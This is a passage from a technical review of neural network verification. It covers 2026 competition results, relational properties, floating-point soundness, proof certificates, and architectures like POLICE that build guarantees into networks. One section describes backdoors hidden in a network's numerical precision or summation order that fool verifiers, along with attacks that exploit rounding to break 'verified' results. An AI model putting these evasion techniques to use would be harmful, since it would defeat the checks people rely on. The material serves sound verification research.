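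Kaulen chose the certified-training problems partly from those that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. The winner solved 38 of the 60, and vibecheck solved 33.

In the traffic-sign networks, most weights are either 1 or −1, and a sign function replaces the ReLU. The sign function is flat except for its jump at zero, so an ordinary gradient search has no slope to follow. No tool proved any property of these networks. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples among the 45 problems, vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one.

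A further 28 failures came from a benchmark that allows only 30 seconds per problem. The CORA team, which proposed it, set this limit because a verifier that takes days is hard to justify in practice. The networks classify small images and have seven layers of 250 ReLUs, which is modest by current standards. Even SuperSimple solved 147 of the 180 problems, only five fewer than the winner, so a problem in this set was usually either easy or too hard to solve in the time allowed.

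A network with few inputs can still be hard to verify. In one benchmark, verifiers must determine whether a small neural controller with six inputs keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 80 problems. The property held in 68 of them, and no other tool proved it in any.

### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, gives the clearest measure of progress. In 2017, Reluplex took 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the networks.

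The contest now checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. PyRAT took less than three seconds, not counting start-up time, on each of the first 45 problems in the list, and the property held in all of them.

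Faster hardware explains only part of this, since nnenum also proved all 139 true properties without a graphics processor. The networks are still not trivial to verify, as SuperSimple proved only 54 of the properties. An unfamiliar network of the same size might take longer, because these networks have been a standard test for nine years and most teams tune their tools to each benchmark.

### A verifier written with an AI agent

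The tool that placed second, vibecheck, was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it vibe-coded, which means that people give instructions in ordinary language and an AI writes the code.

vibecheck combines zonotopes, optimised linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and exact reachable sets with a branch-and-bound search that runs on graphics processors. It solved as many problems as α,β-CROWN on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, one more on TinyImageNet, and fewer on the remaining ten. The organisers recorded no wrong answer from it.

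The people directing the agent were experts. Bak is one of the contest's organisers and had already built nnenum, which solved 1,378 problems in the same year. Most of the methods in vibecheck had already been published, though its developers say its search may be new. α,β-CROWN, by comparison, grew out of a series of papers that began in 2018. Turning published methods into a competitive verifier now seems to take much less work, at least for someone who knows which methods to ask for and has thousands of benchmark problems to check the code against.

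### Properties of two inputs or two networks

Nearly all of these results concern one input to one network, partly because the contest's file format could not express much else. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the format that can refer to several networks, or several uses of the same one, and relate their inputs and outputs.

To check monotonicity in x2 for the running example, the file declares f and a second copy of f, with inputs x and x′ from the square. It then defines a counterexample as a pair with x′1 = x1, x′2 ≥ x2 and f(x′) < f(x). A verifier can return "sat" with x = (0, −1) and x′ = (0, 0), where the output falls from 1 to 0. The same query for x1 returns "unsat", because f never falls as x1 grows.

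Users of the old format had to merge the two copies of the network into one file before verification. The merged file did not mark the copies as identical, so the verifier could not reuse bounds from one for the other. It also was not the file that would run in practice. The new format can mark two networks as identical, or as having the same structure with different weights. The second option is useful for comparing a network before and after retraining, or after rounding its weights to save memory.

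It also allows networks with several inputs or outputs, conditions on values inside a network, and explicit number types, which matter for rounding errors. Limits on the output can now depend on the input. The proposers of an earlier benchmark about steering an aircraft along a taxiway had to add connections that copied the network's inputs to its output so that conditions in the file could involve both.

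All the regular benchmarks of 2026 had a version in the new format, and four in the extended track used only that format. One of these four compares ACAS Xu networks that have the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems, 46 of them by proof, while PyRAT solved 40, vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. Another tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone. All 50 of its properties were false, and four tools found every counterexample, so this benchmark does not yet measure how well tools prove monotonicity.

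Proofs about pairs of inputs are harder partly because both inputs can range over the whole region. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study global robustness, which requires that whenever two inputs in the region are within ε of each other, their outputs are within δ of each other.

In the example, let the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The outputs can then differ by at most 0.2. Bounding the two copies of f separately gives only 2, because each output can lie anywhere between 0 and 2. It is much better to follow the differences through the network, as an earlier tool called RaVeN does. Write Δ for the difference between the two copies, so that each Δz lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. A ReLU can shrink a difference but cannot enlarge it or reverse its sign, so Δy lies between 0 and Δz. The best upper line is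 Δy ≤ Δz/2 + 0.1, and adding the two lines gives

Δf ≤ (Δz1 + Δz2)/2 + 0.2 = Δx1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, improves this bound by splitting on the sign of a difference instead of the state of a ReLU. If Δz is positive, Δy is at most Δz, and if Δz is negative, Δy is at most 0. When both differences are positive, Δf is at most Δz1 + Δz2 = 2Δx1, which is at most 0.2. The other combinations of signs give no larger value, so the method reaches the exact answer.

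SABRE is sound but not complete. Even when Δz is known to be positive, Δy can be anywhere between 0 and Δz, so the tool can split on every sign and still not determine whether the property holds. Fukuda and colleagues report that, on 817 problems with ACAS Xu and small image classifiers, SABRE solved more problems than methods that split on individual ReLUs, and solved them faster.

### The distance to frontier language models

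These tools are nowhere near verifying a frontier language model. Leading developers generally do not publish the sizes of their current models, but GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, almost 1,300 times as many as VGG16. Language models are also transformers, and the vision transformers on which the best tools still fail have at most 76,000 parameters, less than a two-millionth as many as GPT-3.

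None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a model that generates text. The closest is safeNLP, which tests classifiers that recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verified network, which has 128 ReLUs, takes only those numbers as input. The benchmark's proposers generate variants of a sentence by changing characters and words or by rephrasing it, then draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all the variants. A proof covers every point in that box, but not the language model that produced the numbers or a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

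## How far can a "verified" verdict be trusted?

A verifier's proof applies to a mathematical function over a chosen region of inputs. The deployed network computes a slightly different function, because computers round numbers. The verifier may also contain a bug. Even a correct proof may not cover the inputs or the behaviour that matter in use.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^24 = 16,777,216, this format can represent only every second whole number, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. As a result,

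(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

Each neuron adds up many products, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once.

In the running example, f ≤ 2 holds on the whole square, but with no margin. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 5/2^26 (about 0.00000007), 32-bit arithmetic rounds x1 + x2 to 1 + 2^−23 and x1 − x2 to 1 − 2^−24. The exact sum of these is 2 + 2^−24. A computer that does the last addition in 64 bits outputs this value, which violates the property. A computer that uses 32 bits throughout rounds it back to 2. The property f ≤ 2.5 holds on both machines because its margin is millions of times larger than the rounding error.

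Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, to search for inputs with almost no margin on small classifiers of digits and colour photographs. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just reported the network as robust. Then they found the point in the box where the correct class had its smallest lead, and made tiny random changes around it while running the real network. They tried 32 images from each dataset on five implementations of the same network, and found a misclassified image inside the "verified" box in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from the fastest and least exact way of computing convolutions.

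These failures were produced deliberately, so they do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary image. CROWN verified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones, because the looseness of its relaxation happened to act as a safety margin.

That margin disappears if an attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network in which one ReLU's largest possible pre-activation is exactly zero. CROWN classified the ReLU as always off, but rounding in the real network sometimes turned it on. The attacker can then multiply the output by 10 million, so a rounding error changes the answer.

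### Backdoors that depend on the computer

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes an attack that Zombori and others published in 2021. The attack hides a backdoor by causing numerical errors in the optimisation software that some complete verifiers call. Verifiers that relied only on bound propagation detected the backdoor.

Szász and colleagues then built backdoors that exploit the deployed network's arithmetic instead. They added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or the order of the additions. Depending on that result, the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when the batch size changed from 1 image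 to 10.

In a test of eight verifiers in ten configurations, every configuration missed the backdoor that depends on numerical precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of additions. None of the eight computing environments tested triggered that last backdoor, though a different order of additions would.

The usual defence is outward rounding, where the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This guarantees that the interval contains the exact real-number result, but not that it contains every result a computer might produce. Suppose a neuron sums 512 ones, 2^53 and −2^53 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. If the verifier adds them in that order, every step is exact, so its interval contains only 512. But a computer that starts with 2^53 and then adds the ones loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0.

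Bound propagation covers the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and the network always runs the same way. Szász and colleagues expect practical solutions to need such strong assumptions. Jia and Rinard ask developers of verifiers to state which implementations their proofs cover. For example, Ladner and colleagues report that the PyRAT team describes its tool as floating-point sound on ordinary processors.

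Another solution is to restrict the network's weights and activations to coarsely spaced values. If every activation is a multiple of s and every weight is a multiple of t, every exact product is a multiple of st. If st is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed result to the nearest multiple of st recovers the exact value. All implementations then agree with each other and with the verifier.

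### Verifying the program instead of the function

One could also verify the code that will actually run. General-purpose software verifiers can model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, so in principle they avoid the problem.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests how well this works. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct verdict is known for each program, and about half of the properties are false. For some programs with a single input, the researchers found the correct verdict by trying every 32-bit number.

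On average, eight leading software verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. The verifiers could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many of the programs call standard mathematical functions that the verifiers do not fully support, but supplying explicit code for them made little difference.

Benchmarks may help the tools improve. Most tools did much better on neural network code in 2024 than in 2023, after the first version of NeuroCodeBench came out. For now, tools that model rounding exactly cannot handle realistic networks, and tools that can handle larger networks mostly ignore rounding.

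### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 contest

A verifier can also be wrong about the real-valued function it is meant to analyse, simply because of a programming error. Ladner and colleagues counted these incorrect results in the regular track of the 2026 contest:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where most occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
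| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distorted digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

The other five tools, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The bug that corrupted Agate's counterexamples explains much of its total.

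The true number of false proofs could also be higher, because the organisers penalise a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, it earns full points. A low count of incorrect results therefore doesn't show that a tool's proofs are sound. SobolBox bases its "unsat" answers only on sampling, yet it received credit for 204 of them and had only two incorrect results.

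### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench, the set of networks with planted counterexamples, makes false proofs easier to detect. Verifiers often start with a quick attack, and if it succeeds, they never search for a proof. Attacks rarely find the planted points, so the verifier usually has to go on to that search. If it then reports a proof, the planted counterexample shows that the proof is wrong.

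The 2026 contest used two new networks and 60 problems. SuperSimple's gradient search found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and vibecheck found 39. Zhou and colleagues suggest that organisers can keep the planted points secret from verifier developers. In the contest, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, but its tool still got its only incorrect result on that benchmark.

The ACT tool uses a less demanding test. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside the network stay within the computed bounds. A single value outside those bounds reveals a bug, but passing the test does not prove that the bounds are right.

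### What counts as a valid counterexample

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but rounding complicates the check. Until 2026, the contest accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification within a small tolerance, which effectively enlarged the region. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.0001 would admit the input (1.0001, 0), where f = 2.0002, as a counterexample to f ≤ 2, although the property holds on the square. Under those rules, one tool's proof of the property and another tool's counterexample to it could both be valid.

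Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region. The organisers then compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If this output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the result does not count against other tools.

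Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so for a property with almost no margin, the program's output can differ from the exact value that most verifiers reason about.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample, but an "unsat" verdict usually comes with no evidence. A verifier could instead output a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

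The proof follows the search tree. Each leaf is a case with no counterexample, so the linear constraints that describe it contradict each other. By Farkas' lemma, one can then multiply the constraints by suitable coefficients (nonnegative for inequalities, of either sign for equations) and add them up to get an obviously false statement. The proof records these coefficients.

For the property f ≤ 2.5, the three final cases found earlier give the following proof, where y1 and y2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs:

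| Case | Facts about the ReLUs, each with coefficient 1 | Limits of the square, with coefficients | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | y1 = 0 and y2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x1 ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x2 ≤ 1) | y1 + y2 ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = 0 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | y1 + y2 ≤ 2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | y1 + y2 ≤ 2 |

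A counterexample would need y1 + y2 > 2.5. Adding this to any of the sums gives 2.5 < 2, so no counterexample exists.

The checker must confirm that the cases cover the whole region, that every inequality holds in its case, and that the sums are correct. The upper line for y2 in the first row depends on the bounds −2 and 2 for x1 − x2, so the proof has to justify those as well. The checker does not need to choose splits, optimise slopes or run a linear-programming solver. It can also use exact fractions, which removes the verifier's own rounding errors. The result is still a theorem about the network in real arithmetic, so it does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

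Finding the coefficients often takes little computation, because a linear-programming solver can provide them when it shows that a case is empty. In a verifier based on backward bounds, the chosen lines and the multipliers β serve the same purpose. Storing the coefficients can take a lot of space, however. β-CROWN's fastest version examined an average of about 208,000 cases per property on the Base network, and roughly half the cases in such a search are leaves. With 10,000 inequalities per leaf, a full proof could contain a billion coefficients, although many would be zero.

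It is much harder to verify a network entirely inside an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof written with human guidance. According to Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues in *Vehicle*, the largest network anyone has verified this way has a few hundred neurons.

Developers of Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA have published work on producing proofs. The contest does not yet require proofs, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a long-term goal. Until then, trust in an "unsat" verdict rests mainly on the verifier's record and on whether other tools agree.

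### Does the theorem cover what matters?

Most of the contest's properties cover only small boxes around particular inputs or some other part of the possible inputs. If each pixel of a photograph can change by up to 2/255, the box covers about 1.6% of each pixel's range. A second photograph of the same object from a slightly different angle will usually lie outside the box, so the proof does not apply to it. Local robustness also does not mean that the network's answer is right, because a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign throughout the box still counts as robust there.

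When a network has few inputs, a verifier can sometimes check the whole input space. In the cersyve benchmark, the verifier must determine whether a safety certificate for a controlled system is valid at every point of a bounded state space with two to six dimensions. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and refuting six. But each problem includes a mathematical model of how the system moves, so a proof applies to the real system only if that model is accurate enough.

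Daggitt and colleagues show how many assumptions it takes to get from a property of a network to a property of the system around it. In their example, a neural network steers a car along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. They use Agda, an interactive theorem prover, to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step, the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres, and the network satisfies one condition. Whenever the last two sensor readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road, the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25.

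The software rescales readings from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1 before passing them to the network, so the 3.25-metre limits become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The condition also changes, and one of the two queries sent to the verifier contains the limit 2.75, which has no obvious physical meaning. If this conversion contains a mistake, the verifier may correctly prove a property unrelated to keeping the car on the road.

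Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting the two levels. Their tool, Vehicle, lets engineers write the condition once in metres and translates it for training, the verifier and the theorem prover. This removes one source of error, but the final theorem still depends on the assumptions about the wind and the sensor.

### Do guarantees by construction avoid these problems?

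A property that holds by construction needs no search, so a bug in a verifier cannot affect it. One still has to trust the mathematical argument for the architecture and the code that implements it, but checking both once covers every setting of the weights.

Rounding can still break the guarantee. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), always increases with x in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a counterexample in 32-bit arithmetic, where the output is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Increasing x raises both the numerator and the denominator, and rounding can make the computed ratio fall.

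The running example does not have this problem. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, and the additions, the subtraction and the ReLUs in f all preserve order as x1 grows. So f remains monotone in x1 on a real computer, as long as the computer performs the same operations in the same order and precision for both inputs being compared. Whether a guarantee still holds after rounding depends on how it was proved.

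The choice of specification matters as much when a property is built into the network as when it is verified. Some architectures guarantee a property for every possible input, but Balestriero and LeCun's method applies only to a region chosen in advance. The embedding gap affects both verified and built-in properties. For example, if the software reverses the sign of a sensor reading before passing it to a network that is monotone by construction, a higher reading can lower the output.

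## How can a network be forced to be affine on a chosen region?

POLICE, a method by Balestriero and LeCun, adjusts a network's biases to make it affine on a convex region chosen before training. A verifier then has no cases to search in that region.

Sometimes the user wants an affine function. An engineer may know from physics, for example, that the right answer depends linearly on the inputs in one range but not elsewhere. If the user wants to limit the output instead, making the network affine is only a first step, but it makes the limit much easier to check.

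### Shifting the biases

POLICE describes the region, a convex polytope, by its corners. Every point in the region is a weighted average of the corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. During training, the corners pass through the network together with each batch of examples, and each layer goes through four steps.

1. Compute every neuron's pre-activation at every corner.
2. Choose one state for each neuron. Balestriero and LeCun use a majority vote: the neuron will be on if its pre-activation is positive at half of the corners or more, and off otherwise. They note that other rules would also work.
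3. Shift the neuron's bias just far enough that every corner agrees with the chosen state. If the lowest pre-activation is m and the highest is M, the shift is max(0, −m) for a neuron that should be on and −max(0, M) for one that should be off.
4. Apply the layer, with its shifted biases, to the corners and the training examples, and go on to the next layer.

Training computes the loss from the shifted network's output and updates the weights and biases by ordinary gradient descent. The method computes new shifts for every batch, so the network is affine on the region throughout training. After training, the user adds the final shifts to the stored biases, which produces an ordinary ReLU network that runs no slower than any other of its size.

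### Why the corners are enough

Each pre-activation in the first layer is an affine function of the input, so its value at a weighted average of the region's corners is the same weighted average of its corner values. If the corner values are all at least zero, the pre-activation is at least zero throughout the region, so the ReLU is on. If they are all at most zero, the ReLU is off throughout. In both cases, the ReLU's output is affine on the region. When this holds for every ReLU in the first layer, the second layer's pre-activations are also affine there, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the output.

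The method has to make the earlier layers affine on the region first. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and a neuron in the second layer has the pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5. This is 0.5 at both ends of the interval but −0.5 in the middle, so checking only the ends would lead us to conclude wrongly that the neuron is always on.

Equal signs at all corners are sufficient for the network to be affine on the region but not necessary, although Balestriero and LeCun state that they are both. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z for every z, so it is affine even where both ReLUs switch. POLICE's guarantee still holds, but the method also rules out some hidden layers that would have kept the network affine on the region.

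Rounding can make the network slightly violate the guarantee. Whenever the method shifts a bias, the neuron's pre-activation becomes exactly zero at some corner of the region, and Jia and Rinard's attack on CROWN used a ReLU of this kind. The error is normally tiny, and a slightly larger shift would prevent it.

### The example on the whole square

At the four corners of the square, x1 + x2 takes the values 2, 0, 0 and −2, and so does x1 − x2 in a different order. Only one of the four values is positive, so the majority vote turns both neurons off. Each bias shifts by −2, and f becomes

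ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) + ReLU(x1 − x2 − 2),

which is zero on the whole square. Other choices of state would give other affine functions:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Bias shifts | f on the square | Largest f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −2 and −2 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | +2 and −2 | x1 + x2 + 2 | 4 |
| off | on | −2 and +2 | x1 − x2 + 2 | 4 |
| on | on | +2 and +2 | 2·x1 + 4 | 6 |

All four functions are affine, but three of them break the limit f ≤ 2.5, which the original network satisfied. POLICE guarantees that the function is affine on the chosen region, but its values there depend on training.

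The user therefore has to impose the output limit separately, for instance by adding a penalty to the loss whenever f exceeds 2.5 at a corner. The penalty doesn't guarantee that the trained network meets the limit, so the user still has to check it. An affine function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so evaluating f at the four corners proves or refutes the limit on the square. If the check fails, the user can also lower the output bias by the largest excess over 2.5. In the last row of the table this excess is 3.5, and the corrected function is 2·x1 + 0.5. The correction lowers the output at every input, including those outside the square.

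Slopes are even easier to check because an affine function has the same slope everywhere. Balestriero and LeCun point out that one can impose a required slope on the whole region by computing the network's slope at a single point.

In the first row of the table, both ReLUs are off, so training examples inside the square cannot change their weights. Balestriero and LeCun's demonstrations all have two inputs and use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of turning them into zero. With a leaky ReLU, a neuron that is off still contributes a slope that training can adjust.

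### Training time, corners and curvature

Balestriero and LeCun timed training steps for six combinations of network size and input dimension, with batches of 1,024 examples. POLICE made each step take 1.4 to 6.6 times as long. The region in these tests was a simplex, a polytope with D + 1 corners in D dimensions (a triangle when D = 2). With 3,072 input dimensions, adding the 3,073 corners to the batch makes it about four times as large, which fits the measured slowdown of 3.9 times. With two input dimensions, adding three corners cannot explain slowdowns of up to 5.7 times. The other steps of the method probably took most of that extra time, which Balestriero and LeCun expect better code to reduce.

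A box in D dimensions has 2^D corners, far more than a simplex. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network give only 32 corners. A bearing-life property in which 16 sensor readings vary gives 65,536, which is still manageable. For a small colour image, no computer could list all the corners.

On a box, however, the shifts can be found without listing corners. Once the earlier layers are affine on the box, each pre-activation in the next layer equals a·x + d there, with known a and d. CROWN's formula for minimising its final bound over a box then gives the lowest value, the m of step 3, and the same formula with a plus sign gives the highest, M. The majority vote needs a replacement, such as the sign at the centre of the box, but any rule for choosing the sign preserves the guarantee. Computing a and d for every neuron takes about as much work as passing D + 1 points through the network, so the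 method is practical even for an image-sized box.

The loss of flexibility is harder to avoid. Inside the region, the network cannot fit any curve or bend, however many neurons it has. Suppose the function to be learned is the original f, which is 0 at the centre of the square and averages 1 over the four corners. An affine function's value at the centre always equals its average over the corners, so every network that is affine on the square differs from f by at least 0.5 somewhere in it. The function x1 + 0.5 never differs from f by more than 0.5 there.

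This restriction makes the method unattractive for an image classifier even when the computation is feasible. A small box around one photograph protects only that photograph, and the user has to choose the box before training. If the box were large enough to contain all the photographs the classifier will be given, the class scores would be affine functions of the pixels across the whole box.

### Several regions at once

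POLICE forces a network to be affine on one region. If two regions share the same activation pattern, the network is also affine on their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both, because the set of inputs with that pattern is convex. Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025) call this the convex hull problem in *mPOLICE*. Passing the corners of both regions through POLICE together causes this problem. Treating the regions one after the other does not help, because the shifts for the second can undo those for the first.

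In one of their experiments, a network learns the sine function, but its output must equal sin(π/3), about 0.87, on the interval from π/3 to 3π/4 and stay at or below −0.5 on the interval from 4π/3 to 7π/4. If the two intervals shared an activation pattern, the network would compute the same affine function on both. Because that function must be constant on the first interval, it would have the same value on the second, and no choice of weights could satisfy both requirements.

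mPOLICE therefore gives each region its own activation pattern. For each region, it chooses the state of every neuron by a majority vote or from the average pre-activation over the corners. If two regions end up with identical patterns in all layers, it flips a few neurons for one of them, usually those with pre-activations closest to zero.

Shifting biases is no longer enough to enforce these choices. In an example from Ataei and colleagues, a neuron with pre-activation wx + b, where w is positive, should be on over [0, 1] and off over [2, 3]. The first condition requires b ≥ 0 and the second requires b ≤ −3w, so no bias satisfies both. Swapping the two states would solve this case, since any b between −2w and −w then works. But if a neuron ignores x2, no bias can make it on over one square and off over another directly above it.

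For this reason, mPOLICE also changes the weights. In each layer, it solves a small quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squares subject to linear inequalities, to find the smallest change in weights and biases that gives every corner of every region its assigned sign, with a safety margin δ if required.

The running example has only one region, but it still shows how mPOLICE differs from POLICE. The mPOLICE vote counts zeros as positive, so three of the four corners vote for each neuron to be on. With δ = 0, the smallest change to the weights and biases turns the pre-activations into (x1 + x2 + 2)/3 and (x1 − x2 + 2)/3. On the square, f is then (2·x1 + 4)/3, with a maximum of 2. Shifting only the biases, as POLICE does, would have given 2·x1 + 4, with a maximum of 6.

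A quadratic program may have no solution for the chosen signs. For example, with a positive margin, a first-layer neuron cannot be on over [0, 1], off over [2, 3] and on again over [4, 5], because its pre-activation is affine in x. Finding the best signs and weights together is NP-hard, so Ataei and colleagues use the simple rules above.

The guarantee is also weaker than POLICE's during training. Ordinary gradient steps can push a ReLU's switching point back into a region, so the network is certain to be affine there only immediately after an enforcement step. In one regression test, Ataei and colleagues trained for 3,000 passes through the data, enforcing the patterns every 50 passes and once more at the end.

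Output limits again need a penalty. For the limit f ≤ 2.5 and a tolerance ε, the penalty is the sum, over the region's corners, of the squared amount by which f exceeds 2.5 + ε. A network with zero penalty can therefore still break the limit by up to ε. A user who needs the exact limit can train for a slightly stricter one and check the corners after the last enforcement step, since that step may have changed the output.

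In the sine experiment, the network first trained for 1,000 passes over 1,024 points without constraints, then for up to 200 passes with a growing penalty. The measured violation fell from 0.026 to 0.0008. The mean squared error outside the two intervals rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072, so the constraints made the network less accurate where they did not apply. The second stage took 14 of the 61 seconds of training.

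Ataei and colleagues also trained a classifier with 32 hidden neurons to separate two spirals while staying affine on two squares. Its loss jumped when enforcement began after 30 passes, then declined steadily. In this test and the regression test, enforcement increased training time by roughly 5% to 25%. The time for one enforcement step grew roughly in proportion to the number of corners, but much faster with the network's width and depth. They tested at most eight layers of 64 neurons, and their tasks had only one or two inputs, so the results don't show how the method would perform on large networks.

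### Keeping a robot out of a forbidden zone

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a network that chooses actions, by rewarding good results over many attempts. Penalizing dangerous states makes the policy reach them less often but does not rule them out. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) use an affine region to guarantee that the policy avoids them.

Their rule requires y = C·s, a linear function of the robot's state s, to stay at or below d. They define a buffer where y lies between d − r and d, and use POLICE to make the policy affine there. If y never increases while the state is in the buffer, the robot cannot cross it. In a simulation with discrete time steps, the buffer must also be too wide for the robot to jump over in one step.

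If the robot's dynamics were affine too, the rate of change of y would be an affine function of the state, and checking it at the buffer's corners would be enough. Real dynamics are usually not affine, so Bouvier and colleagues use a bound ε on the gap between the true rate and some affine approximation of it. They require the true rate to be at most −2ε at every corner. The approximation is then at most −ε at the corners, and because it is affine, it is at most −ε throughout the buffer. The true rate is at most ε higher, so it is never positive there. This proof requires the value of ε but not the equations of motion.

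In a simulated test, a cart balances a pole, and the buffer is a four-dimensional box with 16 corners. The rule forbids the pole from rotating further outwards when it already leans by 0.1 to 0.2 radians. A policy trained with POLICE reached the maximum reward and met the corner condition after 1,180 attempts. A standard policy with the same penalties also reached the maximum reward but never met the condition on the whole buffer.

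A second test used a simulated arm with seven joints, which had to reach a target next to a forbidden block of space. The table gives results from 500 attempts with each trained policy. TD3 is a standard learning algorithm, and the policies with POLICE also used it. CPO penalises expected violations, and PPO-Barrier learns to estimate which states are safe.

| Training | Reached the target | Reached it without violation | Never entered the block |
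|---|---|---|---|
| POLICE and penalty | 93.4% | 93.4% | 100% |
| POLICE, no penalty | 48.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| TD3 and penalty | 75.8% | 12.0% | 28.4% |
| TD3, no penalty | 99.8% | 48.8% | 53.4% |
| CPO | 2.0% | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| PPO-Barrier | 100% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The second row confirms that, as in the running example, being affine on a region is not enough. A policy that was affine on the buffer but trained without a penalty entered the block in more than half of the attempts, because nothing made the affine function point away from the block.

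The paper's text reports a 40% lead in safe completions, but its table shows POLICE only 7.2 percentage points ahead of PPO-Barrier. The penalty made TD3's violations more frequent, which suggests that this baseline was poorly trained. The theorem covers one linear limit, but the block has six faces, so the 100% result rests more on the 500 measured attempts than on the proof.

Bouvier and colleagues name several limits of their method. They estimate ε from sampled movements, and if the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. Training may never find a policy that meets the corner condition, even when a linear program shows that one exists. The number of corners also doubles with each added state dimension. The formula for boxes above does not directly remove this problem, because the simulator must also be run at each corner to check that y is falling fast enough.

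The theorem also requires the action to affect the rate of change of y immediately. For a position limit, a robot that controls its velocity meets this requirement, but one that controls only its acceleration does not, because it cannot stop at once when moving. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the method to such cases. For a limit y ≤ d, the new buffer lets the robot approach the limit only at speeds below β(d − y), where β is a chosen constant. With β = 2 per second, the robot must approach at less than 2 metres per second when 1 metre away, and at less than 1 metre per second when half a metre away.

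The policy must then keep the acceleration at or below −β times the velocity. This again needs checking only at the corners, with an allowance of 2ε. The velocity plus βy then never increases. This sum starts below βd, so it stays below βd, and the robot slows down before it reaches the limit. The guarantee applies only to a robot that enters the buffer slowly enough, since no policy can stop one already moving too fast. The method was demonstrated on the pole-balancing task and on a simulated space shuttle landing.

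## Which other properties can be built into the architecture?

POLICE makes a network affine on a region, but most properties don't require that. Other architectures guarantee an output limit, monotonicity or limited sensitivity without forcing the network to be affine on the region.

### A cap on one output

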